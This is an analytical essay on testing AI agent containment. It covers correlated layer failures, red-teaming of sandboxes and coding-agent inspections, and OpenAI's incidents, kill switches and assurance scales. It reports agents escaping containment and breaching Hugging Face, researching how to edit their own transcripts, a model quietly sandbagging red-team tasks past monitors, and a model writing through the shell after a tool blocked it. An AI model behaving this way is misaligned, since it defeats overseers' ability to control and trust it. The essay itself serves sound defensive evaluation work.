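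Separate runs may not be independent trials. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in one incident about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A thousand clean runs by agents like these might be parts of one unfinished search for a way past the enforcement layer.

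A clean search therefore shows only that a tester with a given level of skill, access and effort found nothing in a particular version, which is a narrower claim than a failure rate. Srivastava likewise says that results on deliberate misuse hold "for the tested effort and version". Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the search was a month of expert work or an afternoon spent trying a list of known attacks.

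The tester's skill can matter more than anything else. Capable people have tested Linux for decades, but *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found and exploited 948 distinct flaws in the Linux kernel for about $1.2 million.

### Two layers that may fail together

Developers often reply that their agent has more than one layer of protection. If two layers each fail once in 100 attempts, multiplying the rates to conclude that both fail together once in 10,000 is valid only if the failures are independent. Without that assumption, the two rates give only a range for how often both layers fail together. Srivastava takes this range from the mathematician Maurice Fréchet.

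The chance that both layers fail is at most the smaller of their two failure rates, since every double failure is also a failure of the more reliable layer. It can be as low as zero unless the rates add up to more than 1, in which case both layers must sometimes fail together.

If two layers each have a 0.01 probability of failing on an attempt, both could fail together on anywhere from 0 to 100 of 10,000 attempts, on average. Independent failures would produce an average of one. There would be none if each layer stopped every attempt that got past the other, and 100 if every attempt that defeated one also defeated the other, in which case the second layer would add nothing.

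Enforcement layers often share causes of failure. The coding agent's sandbox and its proxy may run on the same kernel and read their rules from the same settings file. If both use language models as judges, an argument that gets past one may well get past the other. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident lists among its lessons that security controls must be robust and independent of one another. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in a later incident both the containment and the kill switch failed. One case can't show whether those two failures had a common cause, but anyone who had multiplied their probabilities would have thought a joint failure very unlikely.

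Testing both layers together is the direct way to bound the joint rate, but a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. A cheaper method uses the identity

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(a \text{ fails})\times P(b \text{ fails}\mid a \text{ fails})$$

First, 299 clean trials bound the failure rate of layer $a$ below 0.01 with 95% confidence. Then the testers collect 299 attempts that do defeat layer $a$ and run them against layer $b$. If layer $b$ stops them all, its failure rate against such attempts is also below 0.01, and the rate at which both layers fail is below 0.0001. Confidence in this combined bound is only about 90%, because either of the two bounds might be wrong. But testers may not be able to produce 299 different attempts that defeat a good layer. Switching layer $a$ off and running ordinary attacks is much easier, but this measures how often layer $b$ fails in general.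 The developer needs to know how often it fails against attacks good enough to defeat layer $a$.

Srivastava treats two controls as possibly correlated unless a test with both degraded shows otherwise. This default seems right for agents, and perhaps even too lenient, because independence protects less against a search than against random failure. Suppose an agent can tell which layer stopped it and can vary its approach to each layer separately. If it needs about 100 attempts to get past the first layer, it can keep what worked and get past the second in about 100 more. That is about 200 attempts in total, compared with 10,000 for blind guessing at both layers at once.

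### Switching controls off and breaking them on purpose

A clean result may only mean that the attacks would have failed anyway. To find out, testers run the same attacks with the control off and then with it on. In Srivastava's invented example, 12 of 40 failures lead to harm without the control, and 1 of 80 does with it. The second rate is about 4% of the first, which suggests that the control removes 96% of the harm. But both samples are small, so Srivastava divides the highest plausible rate with the control by the lowest plausible rate without it. The result is 0.41, so the test supports claiming only a 59% reduction in harm.

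The comparison is fair only if nothing else differs between the two arms. This is hard to achieve with a language model, because an agent acts differently after a refusal than it would have without one. Replaying a fixed list of calls avoids the problem, but it also removes any search from the test.

A developer can also test the red team itself by planting known gaps in a copy of the system before the team starts, for instance a tool that skips the monitor, and counting how many it finds. If the team finds only 12 of 20, its failure to find any real gap is weak evidence that none exist. If it finds all 20, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 14% on the share of similar gaps it would miss. That bound may not hold for the dangerous gaps, which are the ones the developer has not thought of and are probably harder to find than the planted ones.

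The same method can also test the people who approve an agent's actions. Srivastava credits human oversight only when someone has seeded errors into the reviewer's queue at a realistic workload and measured how many the reviewer caught, how quickly, and how often the reviewer stopped something harmless. The workload matters because a reviewer who has already approved two hundred routine commands that day may perform much worse than one who sees ten suspicious examples in a study. If the reviewer can't block or reverse the action, the claim of oversight is false.

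Forced outages test whether the layer fails closed. Srivastava's list includes partial outages, degraded dependencies, heavy load and the failure of the monitor itself. For the coding agent, a tester could stop the proxy mid-request, make the policy file unreadable, fill the disk that holds the log, or restart the machine while an approval is pending. The forbidden write should still fail in each case.

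Outage tests are among the few tests where a clean result is good evidence, because a small enforcement layer has few dependencies and a tester can break each one in turn. Combinations of outages are harder to cover, since 15 dependencies allow only 15 single outages but 105 pairs and more than 32,000 combinations in all.

Testers can also look directly for a missing check, which none of these tests does. They have a program try a harmless forbidden action by every route on the developer's list, then compare the monitor's log with an independent record of what changed on the disk and at the hosting site. Any change without a matching decision in the log reveals an unmediated path. As with the design analysis, a route that nobody listed stays untested.

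### What the test environment leaves out

Even a well-chosen test usually runs on a copy of the real system. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) offers a framework for judging what evidence from such a copy supports. It uses "sandbox" to mean the whole bounded experiment around an AI system, a broader sense than the restricted environment the word has meant so far. Such an experiment has eight parts: the system under test, its environment, the boundary around both, the inputs the tester can vary, the recording instruments, the means of intervening, the preserved evidence and the residual risk.

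Test reports tend to omit the residual risk, which includes whatever could still cross the boundary and any conditions the test didn't reproduce. For example, if the coding agent's testers replace the hosting site with a stand-in that accepts pushes but doesn't start automated jobs, the route through those jobs remains a residual risk no matter how many clean runs they record.

Singh and colleagues define fifteen dimensions for measuring evidence, each relative to a particular claim. Under their weakest-link rule, a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the evidence on the weakest dimension it needs. For example, 2,995 clean trials in which every write went through the file tool are a large sample, but they cover only one of the agent's ways to write a file, so they can't support a claim about all writes. An average across the dimensions could hide this. Someone still has to decide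 which dimensions a claim needs, and a developer in a hurry may choose too few.

The framework also covers attacks on the experiment itself, a practical concern with agents. METR found that the agents in the July incident had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, so the record of a containment test should come from instruments the agent can't reach. The test also needs a second boundary around the one under attack, because a successful attack would otherwise release the agent into the developer's real systems.

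### OpenAI's tests of its own containment

The largest published effort of this kind is OpenAI's. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was raising security standards for its training and evaluation environments, at great cost and with delays to its research. In September a research model still gained limited internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes OpenAI's response, which combined an offline training environment with large-scale red-teaming by its strongest models.

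According to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026), OpenAI gave teams of agents three goals: reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries, and communicate between environments that were supposed to be isolated. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, the units of text that models read and write. OpenAI told them to look for vulnerabilities and sometimes gave them source code and technical documentation.

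DIGIT gives no total for the findings, but some were serious. In several experiments, agents escaped a virtual machine and could run code on its host. Agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that offered limited internet access, and in services for authentication, logging and monitoring. They also found ways to pass information between isolated environments, though OpenAI considered most of these slow and difficult to exploit.

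"Almost every" is more informative than a count. Forty flaws could be a good or a bad result depending on how many services the agents examined, but if nearly all of them had a weakness, it is sensible to assume that a similar, unexamined service has one too. This favours removing routes over testing them, and the offline environment removes many. The flaws in logging and monitoring are also a concern because developers rely on those services to detect containment failures, so an agent that can defeat both containment and the services monitoring it can make two layers fail together.

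The testers had advantages that an ordinary agent lacks, including the instructions and the source code, so the findings don't show that a model in training would have discovered the same flaws on its own. But these advantages make the test better for judging the defences, because a clean result against a well-informed attacker also covers less informed ones.

OpenAI patched software, tightened network restrictions and added monitoring. It also worked with the maintainers of Kata Containers, gVisor and Moby/Docker, open-source projects that many developers use to isolate programs, to fix flaws in their code. Anthropic recommends gVisor for strengthening containers, so anyone who followed that advice had been relying on protection that stronger testers later showed to be flawed. Those developers only need to install the updates to benefit from the fixes.

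It is harder to estimate how many flaws remain, but it helps to know how often separate testers report the same flaw. If 100 reports include 40 flaws that only one tester found, the standard Good–Turing estimate gives about a 40% chance that the next report will describe something new. With only three such flaws, the chance is about 3%, and testers of that kind have found nearly everything they can. The estimate requires testers who don't share notes, so it doesn't suit a single team of cooperating agents. A company could run several such teams in isolation to get both cooperation and independence, then repeat the whole search after the fixes.

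OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) presents sandboxing as one safeguard alongside alignment, blocking and monitoring. OpenAI's strongest models now test the containment continually, and they should find fewer faults as fixes accumulate. The company will then need a way to tell whether a clean result means that the boundary is sound or that the model is holding back. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that the model underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Planted faults would expose a model that holds back on everything, but not one that recognises the planted faults, reports them all and leaves out a real one.

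## Observation: inspections of shipping agents and the record of controls in use

Few developers have the resources to red-team their containment on OpenAI's scale, but anyone can install a coding agent already on the market and find out which of its controls work. Li and colleagues, whose paper compares prompt rules with Anderson's requirements, carried out a large inspection of this kind in October 2026. They treat a coding agent as an operating system because it starts programs, manages files, loads extensions and keeps its state between sessions, and they ask how many of an operating system's protections the agent also has.

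### A checklist from operating-system textbooks

The checklist comes from standard textbooks on operating systems and has 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems, such as files, networking, identity and resource accounting. A list built from known attacks on agents would contain only weaknesses already found. For example, the textbook list includes a system clock, but Li and colleagues found no existing classification of agent attacks with a category for time. When they tested three coding agents, a false date in a note changed nothing in 30 runs, but the agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. This matters for any rule that forbids an action until a certain day.

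For each mechanism, the researchers looked for a counterpart in the documentation of five agents, in their source code where it was public, and in the research literature since 2022. They then assigned a verdict.

| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | The agent has the mechanism, and it works essentially as in an operating system | 11 |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | 26 |
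| Mutated | The mechanism exists but behaves differently; for example, resuming a session restores its text but not the state of its programs | 14 |
| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | 65 |

A fifth verdict, "novel", covers nine problems with no precedent in operating systems, such as a token budget that also limits spending. The counts in the table already add up to 116, so these nine are presumably also counted under the other verdicts.

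Anderson's requirements are the test for whether a protection counts as intact or degraded. Li and colleagues consider a degraded mechanism the most dangerous kind, because the system appears to have protection. Only four of the 11 intact mechanisms are protections: hooks that intercept tool calls, separate address spaces, virtualisation and sandboxing. All four sit at the boundary between the agent and its host, which is fairly encouraging for building an enforcement layer there.

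The count of 65 missing mechanisms measures how well agents protect themselves internally, not how many vulnerabilities they have. Each entry counts equally, so the lack of a debugger weighs as much as the lack of separate privilege levels. The textbooks also describe machines that many people and programs share, and when the agent is just one program among others, the host should provide some of those mechanisms. For example, a coding agent may have no memory limit of its own, but the container around it can have one. Li and colleagues deliberately exclude such outside help, so a sandbox around the whole agent changes none of their verdicts. An owner who relies on an outside boundary still has to examine that boundary.

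Most of the verdicts, 84 of 116, also come from analysing documentation and design, and the researchers describe these as arguments, not observations. A verdict of "degraded" would be wrong if the code contained even one check that blocks an operation whatever the model outputs.

### Thirteen experiments on three products

Documents often don't show whether ordinary code enforces a rule or the scaffold merely instructs the model to follow it. Li and colleagues therefore tested 25 of the mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. Each run started in a fresh container without internet access. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which shows whether the scaffold blocks an action regardless of what a model would choose. In others, a real model did the task.

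The researchers judged each result by inspecting the container afterwards rather than relying on the tools' reports. They also counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it. Both precautions are worth copying, because a tool can report a success or a refusal that didn't happen, and an action the agent never attempted can look like one that a control blocked.

Sixteen of the 25 mechanisms behaved as the analysis had predicted. The experiments made the description of seven others more precise. They changed the verdict on the remaining two from missing to degraded, because the products had a way to identify a running task and a way to label which agent had sent a message, but neither was reliable.

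The main lesson for mediation is that a check in one tool does not protect a resource that other tools can reach. With approval prompts switched off, Gemini CLI's file tool still blocked writes outside the project directory, but a shell command could write to the same place. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. No attacker was needed, because the model had a task to finish and the shell worked.

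Network access followed the same pattern. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the requested host, but in all three products a shell command reached an internal host.

The file experiment shows that a refusal from one tool is poor evidence of a rule that the whole system enforces. An owner who stopped testing after the file tool refused one forbidden write would have wrongly concluded that the system blocked such writes. The experiment doesn't show that the products are unsafe as shipped, because it used a mode that exists to remove restrictions. In their other modes, Codex CLI confines the agent with a sandbox in the kernel, and Claude Code asks the user for approval.

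### Good behaviour that looks like a control

With a real model in charge, the agent reached the internal host in five of five runs under Codex CLI, one of five under Gemini CLI and none under Claude Code. The scripted runs show that Claude Code doesn't block such connections. The real model never tried to make one under Claude Code, so its runs alone could wrongly suggest that Claude Code blocks them.

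Five clean runs are also weak evidence about the model, because by the zero-failure formula they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. An experiment on simultaneous edits had more runs. Most of the tools in it had no check to stop the agent from overwriting someone else's change to a file, but the model preserved the other change in all 99 valid runs, either by rereading the file or by adding to it. That is reassuring about this model on these tasks, but those tools will still lack the check if the owner switches to another model.

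An enforcement layer is hard to judge by its record in use because a well-behaved agent rarely tests it. Months of normal operation may contain hardly any attempts that the layer had to stop, in which case the record mostly reflects the agent's behavior. Scripted calls avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the agent tends to do, and they are easy enough to repeat with each release.

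The agent's own records are also a poor source. With prompts switched off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their transcripts, and all three products loaded an altered transcript without checking where the changes came from. All three could also edit their settings files, although the experiment didn't establish whether they would adopt the new settings. Li and colleagues rank a log that the agent can't write to among the most urgent missing protections.

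### What the choice of products limits

The experiments cover one version each of three products, and scaffolds change quickly. The researchers ran the products without a human user, so the results provide little evidence about how approval prompts work in practice. They also connected all three products to the same OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol. This makes the scaffolds easier to compare, but the real-model runs don't show how Claude Code behaves with Claude or Gemini CLI with Gemini.

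Li and colleagues call the tested mechanisms "a selection, not a sample". They chose mechanisms that a run could test safely and preferred those that the documents left in doubt. They calculate that if the 84 untested verdicts changed at the same rate as the tested ones, at least half of all the mechanisms would still be missing. That rate may be too high for the untested verdicts, since the doubtful cases were the most likely to change. But testing some of the remaining mechanisms would require access to the vendor's systems or long observation, and nobody knows how well documents predict the results for those. The tests of files, the shell and network access are better evidence than the overall count, and they matter most for the coding agent.

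### Response times at OpenAI

A test in a container can reveal a missing check, but evidence of how quickly people react to a real control failure has to come from operation. Much of the public record comes from OpenAI.

In July 2026, models under evaluation at OpenAI left an isolated environment through a service they had permission to use. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, staff had seen warning signs in May and had decided after an alert in June that the evaluation could continue. The dates in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) show that OpenAI took twelve days to establish its agents' role. The main activity began on July 8, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed the breach on July 16. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to its own agents, and it established their role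 on July 20.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often a released product would do something similar, but much better evidence about detection, because the people and tools monitoring the environment were the real ones and the delay in detection wasn't part of a drill.

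A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out stricter monitoring rules. Detectors that read the model's internal activity run on every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

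The August rule sensibly requires on-call staff to have a reason to let the evaluation continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it.

The next known case came on 20 September, when an agent reached the public internet from a training sandbox. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside service, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models.

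Detection time had fallen from days to minutes, but the response was much slower than intended under the August rule. If this alert belonged to the highest category, the teams should have paused the run about 42 minutes after the first query, and they stopped it two hours after that point. A written procedure is rather weak evidence until people have had to follow it, and so is an automatic stop until someone has triggered it under realistic conditions. This single case refutes any claim that the stop always worked, but it can't establish a typical response time.

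### Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a central system for tracking and stopping jobs on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the system of that name, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The Chinese news site behind 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains the sequence:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job that should stop.
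2. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request, and the model generates nothing more for that job.

The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions that saves the software from checking with Control Room every time. A job can therefore keep running briefly after somebody has withdrawn its permission. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of reusing the results of earlier checks for this reason, and OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

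According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it governs until the service returns, as 凤凰网 reports. This is a clear improvement on a stop that is used only in an emergency, because such a stop can be broken for months before anyone notices. A breakdown of Control Room interrupts a great deal of research, so people notice at once. But Control Room could be running properly and still not help if the order to stop never arrived or named the wrong job.

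OpenAI writes that the system connects every research workload that uses a model. This claim needs its own evidence because, like complete mediation, it allows no exceptions. According to 凤凰网, the fail-closed behaviour so far applies to all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. A job that obtained a model's output in some other way would not send a permission request, so Control Room couldn't refuse it. One way to look for such gaps would be to run attacks like those OpenAI directed at its containment.

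Refusing further output also doesn't stop a script the agent has already started. Li and colleagues found a small version of this problem in Claude Code, whose stop command reported success and removed the task from its task list while the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process, and Gemini CLI gave the model no stop tool. A proper stop for the coding agent would also have to shut down the container and revoke the credential. The owner should then check the list of running processes to confirm that it worked.

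It would be a mistake to set 35 seconds directly against two and a half hours. The shorter figure is a stated maximum that starts when someone or something decides to intervene. The longer one is an observed time that starts with the alert, so it includes the time people took to decide and act. Let $T$ be the time from the first forbidden action to the end of the job:

$$T = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}}$$

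Control Room shortens only the last term. With the September detection time, the full 30 minutes for a decision and a 35-second stop, $T$ is still about 43 minutes. If the stop order had gone out as soon as the staff member acknowledged the alert, the episode would have lasted just under 16 minutes, including the 12 minutes before anyone could have known.

### Monitoring detects and mediation prevents

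OpenAI's August rules distinguish monitoring, which detects troubling behaviour and allows a response, from security measures, which limit what a model can reach or affect. Despite its name, a reference monitor belongs with the security measures. The difference is whether an action has to wait for a verdict. A proxy that holds the coding agent's request until it has been checked against the policy is mediating, while a program that reads the proxy's log and raises an alarm is monitoring, even if it reads the log within a second.

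If the coding agent tries to delete a branch that belongs to someone else, mediation would block the request. Monitoring may detect the deletion and pause the agent, which protects the remaining branches but doesn't restore the deleted one. This matters more the faster the agent works, and an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day takes about seven a minute.

| Interval | Length | Actions by one such agent |
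|---|---|---|
| First successful query to alert, September | About 12 minutes | About 80 |
| Alert to manual stop, September | About 2.5 hours | About 1,040 |
| Time allowed to rule out a false alarm | 30 minutes | About 210 |
| Control Room's maximum after a decision to stop | 35 seconds | About 4 |

At that pace, a thousand agents would take about 4,000 actions within the 35 seconds, or about four each. Even the longest of these intervals may be tolerable if the agents are editing files that have a good backup. But an agent could publish a private key with a single action. Anyone whose argument relies on monitoring therefore has to state how much damage an agent could do before the stop takes effect, and whether anyone could reverse it.

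A monitor can prevent later actions, so observation and prevention overlap in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, in limited internal use, showed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and added a monitor that checks the whole session for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false. A check that considers one action at a time would miss a suspicious sequence in which each step is permissible.

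OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, with large differences between workloads. An ordinary policy check like Agenra's takes almost none by comparison, but it can only apply rules that someone has written, to actions that reach it. A monitor may detect harm that no rule describes. If it draws on records from the disk, the network or the hosting site, it may also detect an effect for which the enforcement layer has no decision on file, which reveals an unmediated path.

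Monitoring also has gaps. Before August, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of its frontier models and on their reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not covered some other training and inference with tools. A lack of alerts from an unmonitored workload is not evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Why a clean log can mislead

The enforcement layer's own log omits every action that bypassed the layer. Inspecting the system directly is better but still incomplete. Li and colleagues sampled the list of running processes to see what the agents left behind, and missed one of fifteen short-lived helper programs, even though the container was small and they were looking for such programs.

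Failures that someone inside a company notices may still not become public. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Later that month, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced voluntary disclosure rules, together with six reports from the preceding six months. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also has guidelines for investigating such incidents. These steps make the record more useful, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from six reports because they don't know how many incidents went unnoticed or how much activity the company monitored.

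Incidents that outsiders find could help to estimate how many a company misses. Suppose outsiders find five incidents on their own, and the company's internal log already contains four of them. This suggests that the company detects about 80% of its incidents, so if the log has 40 entries, there were probably about 50 incidents in all. Five incidents is a very small sample, and the estimate is likely to be too favourable because outsiders mostly find conspicuous incidents, such as thousands of posts on a public website, which the company's monitors are also more likely to catch.

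People with access to the internal records could do much better. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations that study or test AI models (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. These assessors could plant harmless violations and time the response, or compare the incident list with raw network records to see what the monitors had missed.

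## Schemes that turn evidence into a level or a safety case

Even with full access to a company's records, assessors would have a mix of design reviews, proofs, red-team reports and incident logs, and someone would have to decide whether that evidence justifies letting the agent run. One way to organise that decision is to give the enforcement layer an assurance level, and another is to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

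### What the current scales grade

R-BED, Srivastava's framework for evaluating AI systems as deployed, uses separate scales for how well a control has been shown to work and how independent the people who produced the evidence are from those who built the system. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) grades a company's use of an agent on twelve dimensions, such as policy enforcement, tool safety and behaviour under failure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

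| Scale | What it grades | Steps, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| R-BED control ladder (L0–L3) | One control | Present, designed, observed, verified |
| R-BED independence levels (I0–I3) | Whoever produced the evidence | The building or operating team; a separate team in the same reporting line; an internal function with its own reporting line; an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome |
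| CAGE-1 maturity levels (0–4) | Each of twelve dimensions of a deployment | Uncontrolled, manual, defined, enforced, assured |
| AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) | An audit of an AI company | Limited, moderate, high, very high |

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, and that conclusion may be that the company's safeguards are very poor. "AAL-3" on a company's website would therefore mean little without the auditors' findings.

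At AAL-1, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system. They query the model from outside, read a limited set of internal documents and accept most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they work for months, interview staff, read logs and safety documents, and repeat a sample of the company's own tests. AAL-3 involves several years of full access and continuous monitoring. AAL-4 adds measures such as hardware checks and unannounced inspections, so that auditors could detect deliberate deception by a well-resourced company. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that AAL-1 costs $300,000–$600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

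An AAL-1 audit might find basic failures in an enforcement layer, but it can't reveal gaps between documents and practice. The auditors would probably miss a proxy whose live settings differ from the documented ones. AAL-2 auditors would check the settings in the areas they sample and assume that the rest are similar. That assumption is reasonable for a claim like "staff follow the release checklist", but it is poorly suited to a claim of complete mediation, which a single unmediated route outside the sample can refute.

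### The coding agent on R-BED's ladder

Suppose the owner has moved the coding agent into a container behind the proxy described earlier. The proxy holds the hosting site's credential and forwards changes only to the test repository. The table shows how the proxy could reach each level. The levels are cumulative, so a strong test result can't make up for a missing design review.

| Level | Document or test that earns it | What would hold the proxy back |
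|---|---|---|
| L0, present | An inventory entry with the proxy's version, settings and rule | Nobody has recorded which proxy is running |
| L1, designed | A reviewed list of routes, with the argument that every change to the site has to pass through the proxy and that the proxy fails closed | A copy of the credential in the agent's environment, a policy file the agent can edit, or automated jobs on the site with wider access |
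| L2, observed | 299 forced attempts over all the listed routes with no forbidden change, if the owner set a limit of 1 in 100 beforehand, and outage tests that also pass | One forbidden change gets through, or the owner chose the limit after seeing the results |
| L3, verified | Confirmation of the test evidence by an assessor at I2 or I3 | Only the building team, or another team under the same manager, has checked the evidence |

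A rule in the prompt can reach L0, since it exists and someone can write it down. It can't reach L1, which requires a control that is enforced outside the model's judgement and that the model can't bypass. A permission check in the file tool also stops at L0 if the model can reach the same files through the shell.

L1 resembles Anderson's requirements, except that it doesn't require the control to be small enough to analyse. A reviewer has to ask whether the agent can avoid the control and whether the control fails safely. A proxy of 900 lines and one of 200,000 lines could both reach L1, although a review of the larger one would be much weaker evidence. The ladder also doesn't specify who does the review, so the team that built the proxy could do it.

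A proxy that misses its limit stays at L1, but the limit matters more than the level. Srivastava's worked example, a customer-support agent that can issue refunds, uses a limit of 10%. That limit is for a restricted pilot in which people still approve refunds, and Srivastava notes that a general release would need a far lower one. An owner who accepts 10% needs about a hundredth as many clean attempts as one who insists on 0.1%, yet both can then claim L2. A buyer should ask for the limit and the list of attempts along with the level.

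A small company might be unable to reach L3. It has no internal function with a separate reporting line, so it would need an outside assessor, who may not be commercially independent of the outcome if they hope for repeat business. Under R-BED, a control should reach L3, and must reach at least L2, when a risk argument relies on it to prevent severe or irreversible harm. The owner couldn't take back a private key that the agent had published, although they could restore a deleted branch from a backup. The proxy would therefore have to reach at least L2 if the owner relies on it to prevent private keys from leaking.

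A formal proof has no obvious place among these levels. Srivastava accepts formal verification as evidence that a control works, but defines L2 by measured performance under challenge. Under a literal reading of that definition, a proxy with a proved decision function and no attack tests would stay at L1. That placement is partly justified, because the proof would not show that requests reach the function.

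R-BED also marks each claim about the system as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. In the refund example, an independent tester forced 60 attempts at an excessive refund, and none went through. That was enough to support the claim that the control rejects such refunds, within the 10% limit. The stronger claim that no unauthorised refund is ever completed stayed unresolved, because there was no evidence from conditions close to real use. The result was a 30-day pilot on 5% of support tickets, with full deployment still blocked.

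The coding agent's proxy could likewise reach L3 while the claim "the agent never changes another repository" remained unresolved. Keeping the level separate from the claim is probably R-BED's best feature for judging an enforcement layer, because a good rating for one control then can't settle a claim about every action. But Srivastava doesn't say how much evidence from real use would settle such a claim, and no number of days without a violation would prove it.

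### The same proxy under CAGE-1

The proxy would probably get a higher grade sooner under CAGE-1. For policy enforcement, a written rule that isn't consistently enforced is level 2, "defined". Once the proxy applies the rule while the agent runs, the rule reaches level 3, "enforced". Level 4, "assured", also requires the behaviour to be monitored, evidenced and replayable. Sure wants deployments to reach level 3 or 4 on every high-risk dimension before production.

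The evidence for level 4 consists largely of receipts, which record who requested each proposed action, what authority they had, which version of the policy applied and what the control decided. An evaluator can then replay the decision under changed conditions. In one of Sure's illustrations, a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment, but payments above $50,000 need extra approval. The control holds the payment and writes a receipt. When the evaluator adds the approval and replays the request, the control allows the payment.

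Replay is a useful test that R-BED's ladder doesn't specifically require. If the proxy refuses a push to the main repository, the cause might be the policy or an unrelated network fault. Repeating the request in a test copy, with permission added, shows which it was.

But a write that bypasses the layer leaves no receipt. Sure tells evaluators to check whether the controls intercept the agent's actions before they reach the systems they would change, and to include adversarial scenarios, but the level definitions set no failure rate and don't say who must do the evaluation. A proxy with excellent records and no attack tests could reach level 4 for policy enforcement in CAGE-1 but only L1 in R-BED. A proxy that an independent team had attacked thoroughly, but whose decisions nobody could replay, might reach L3 in R-BED and stop at level 3 in CAGE-1.

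CAGE-1 has another scale, also numbered from 0 to 4, for how much an agent may do by itself. At level 2 of this scale, a person approves each action before it takes effect, and at level 3 the agent acts alone within set limits. "A level 3 agent" could therefore refer to the strength of the controls or to the agent's freedom, so a contract that uses the phrase has to specify which.

### Requirements without levels

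AARM sets minimum requirements for compliance but does not grade products into levels. Errico sets the minimum partly to stop vendors from applying the name to products that do much less. By Errico's definition, a compliant system intercepts actions before they execute and tracks what has happened in the session. It compares each action with the policy and with what the user seems to want, enforces a decision, and keeps a tamper-evident record. It can allow, deny, modify or defer the action, or ask for further authorisation.

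These are mostly features in the Department of Defense's sense. A common list helps buyers compare products, since two vendors may mean quite different things by "runtime protection". The list doesn't cover whether every action in a buyer's installation reaches the product, which depends on where the product sits and what else the agent can use.

NIST's control AC-25, "Reference Monitor", comes much closer to the subject, but none of the catalogue's baselines includes it, so an organisation that starts from one has to add it. The natural place to add it is an overlay, a published set of adjustments that fits the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST proposed overlays for AI systems in August 2025 and planned separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. It is uncertain whether the agent overlays include AC-25, so a developer who follows them may still need to add it.

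Adopting R-BED would not close this gap either. Srivastava maps it to a different NIST document, the AI Risk Management Framework, which lists voluntary outcomes for managing risk. R-BED bears at least partly on 51 of that framework's 72 subcategories, but the mapping doesn't cover the control catalogue.

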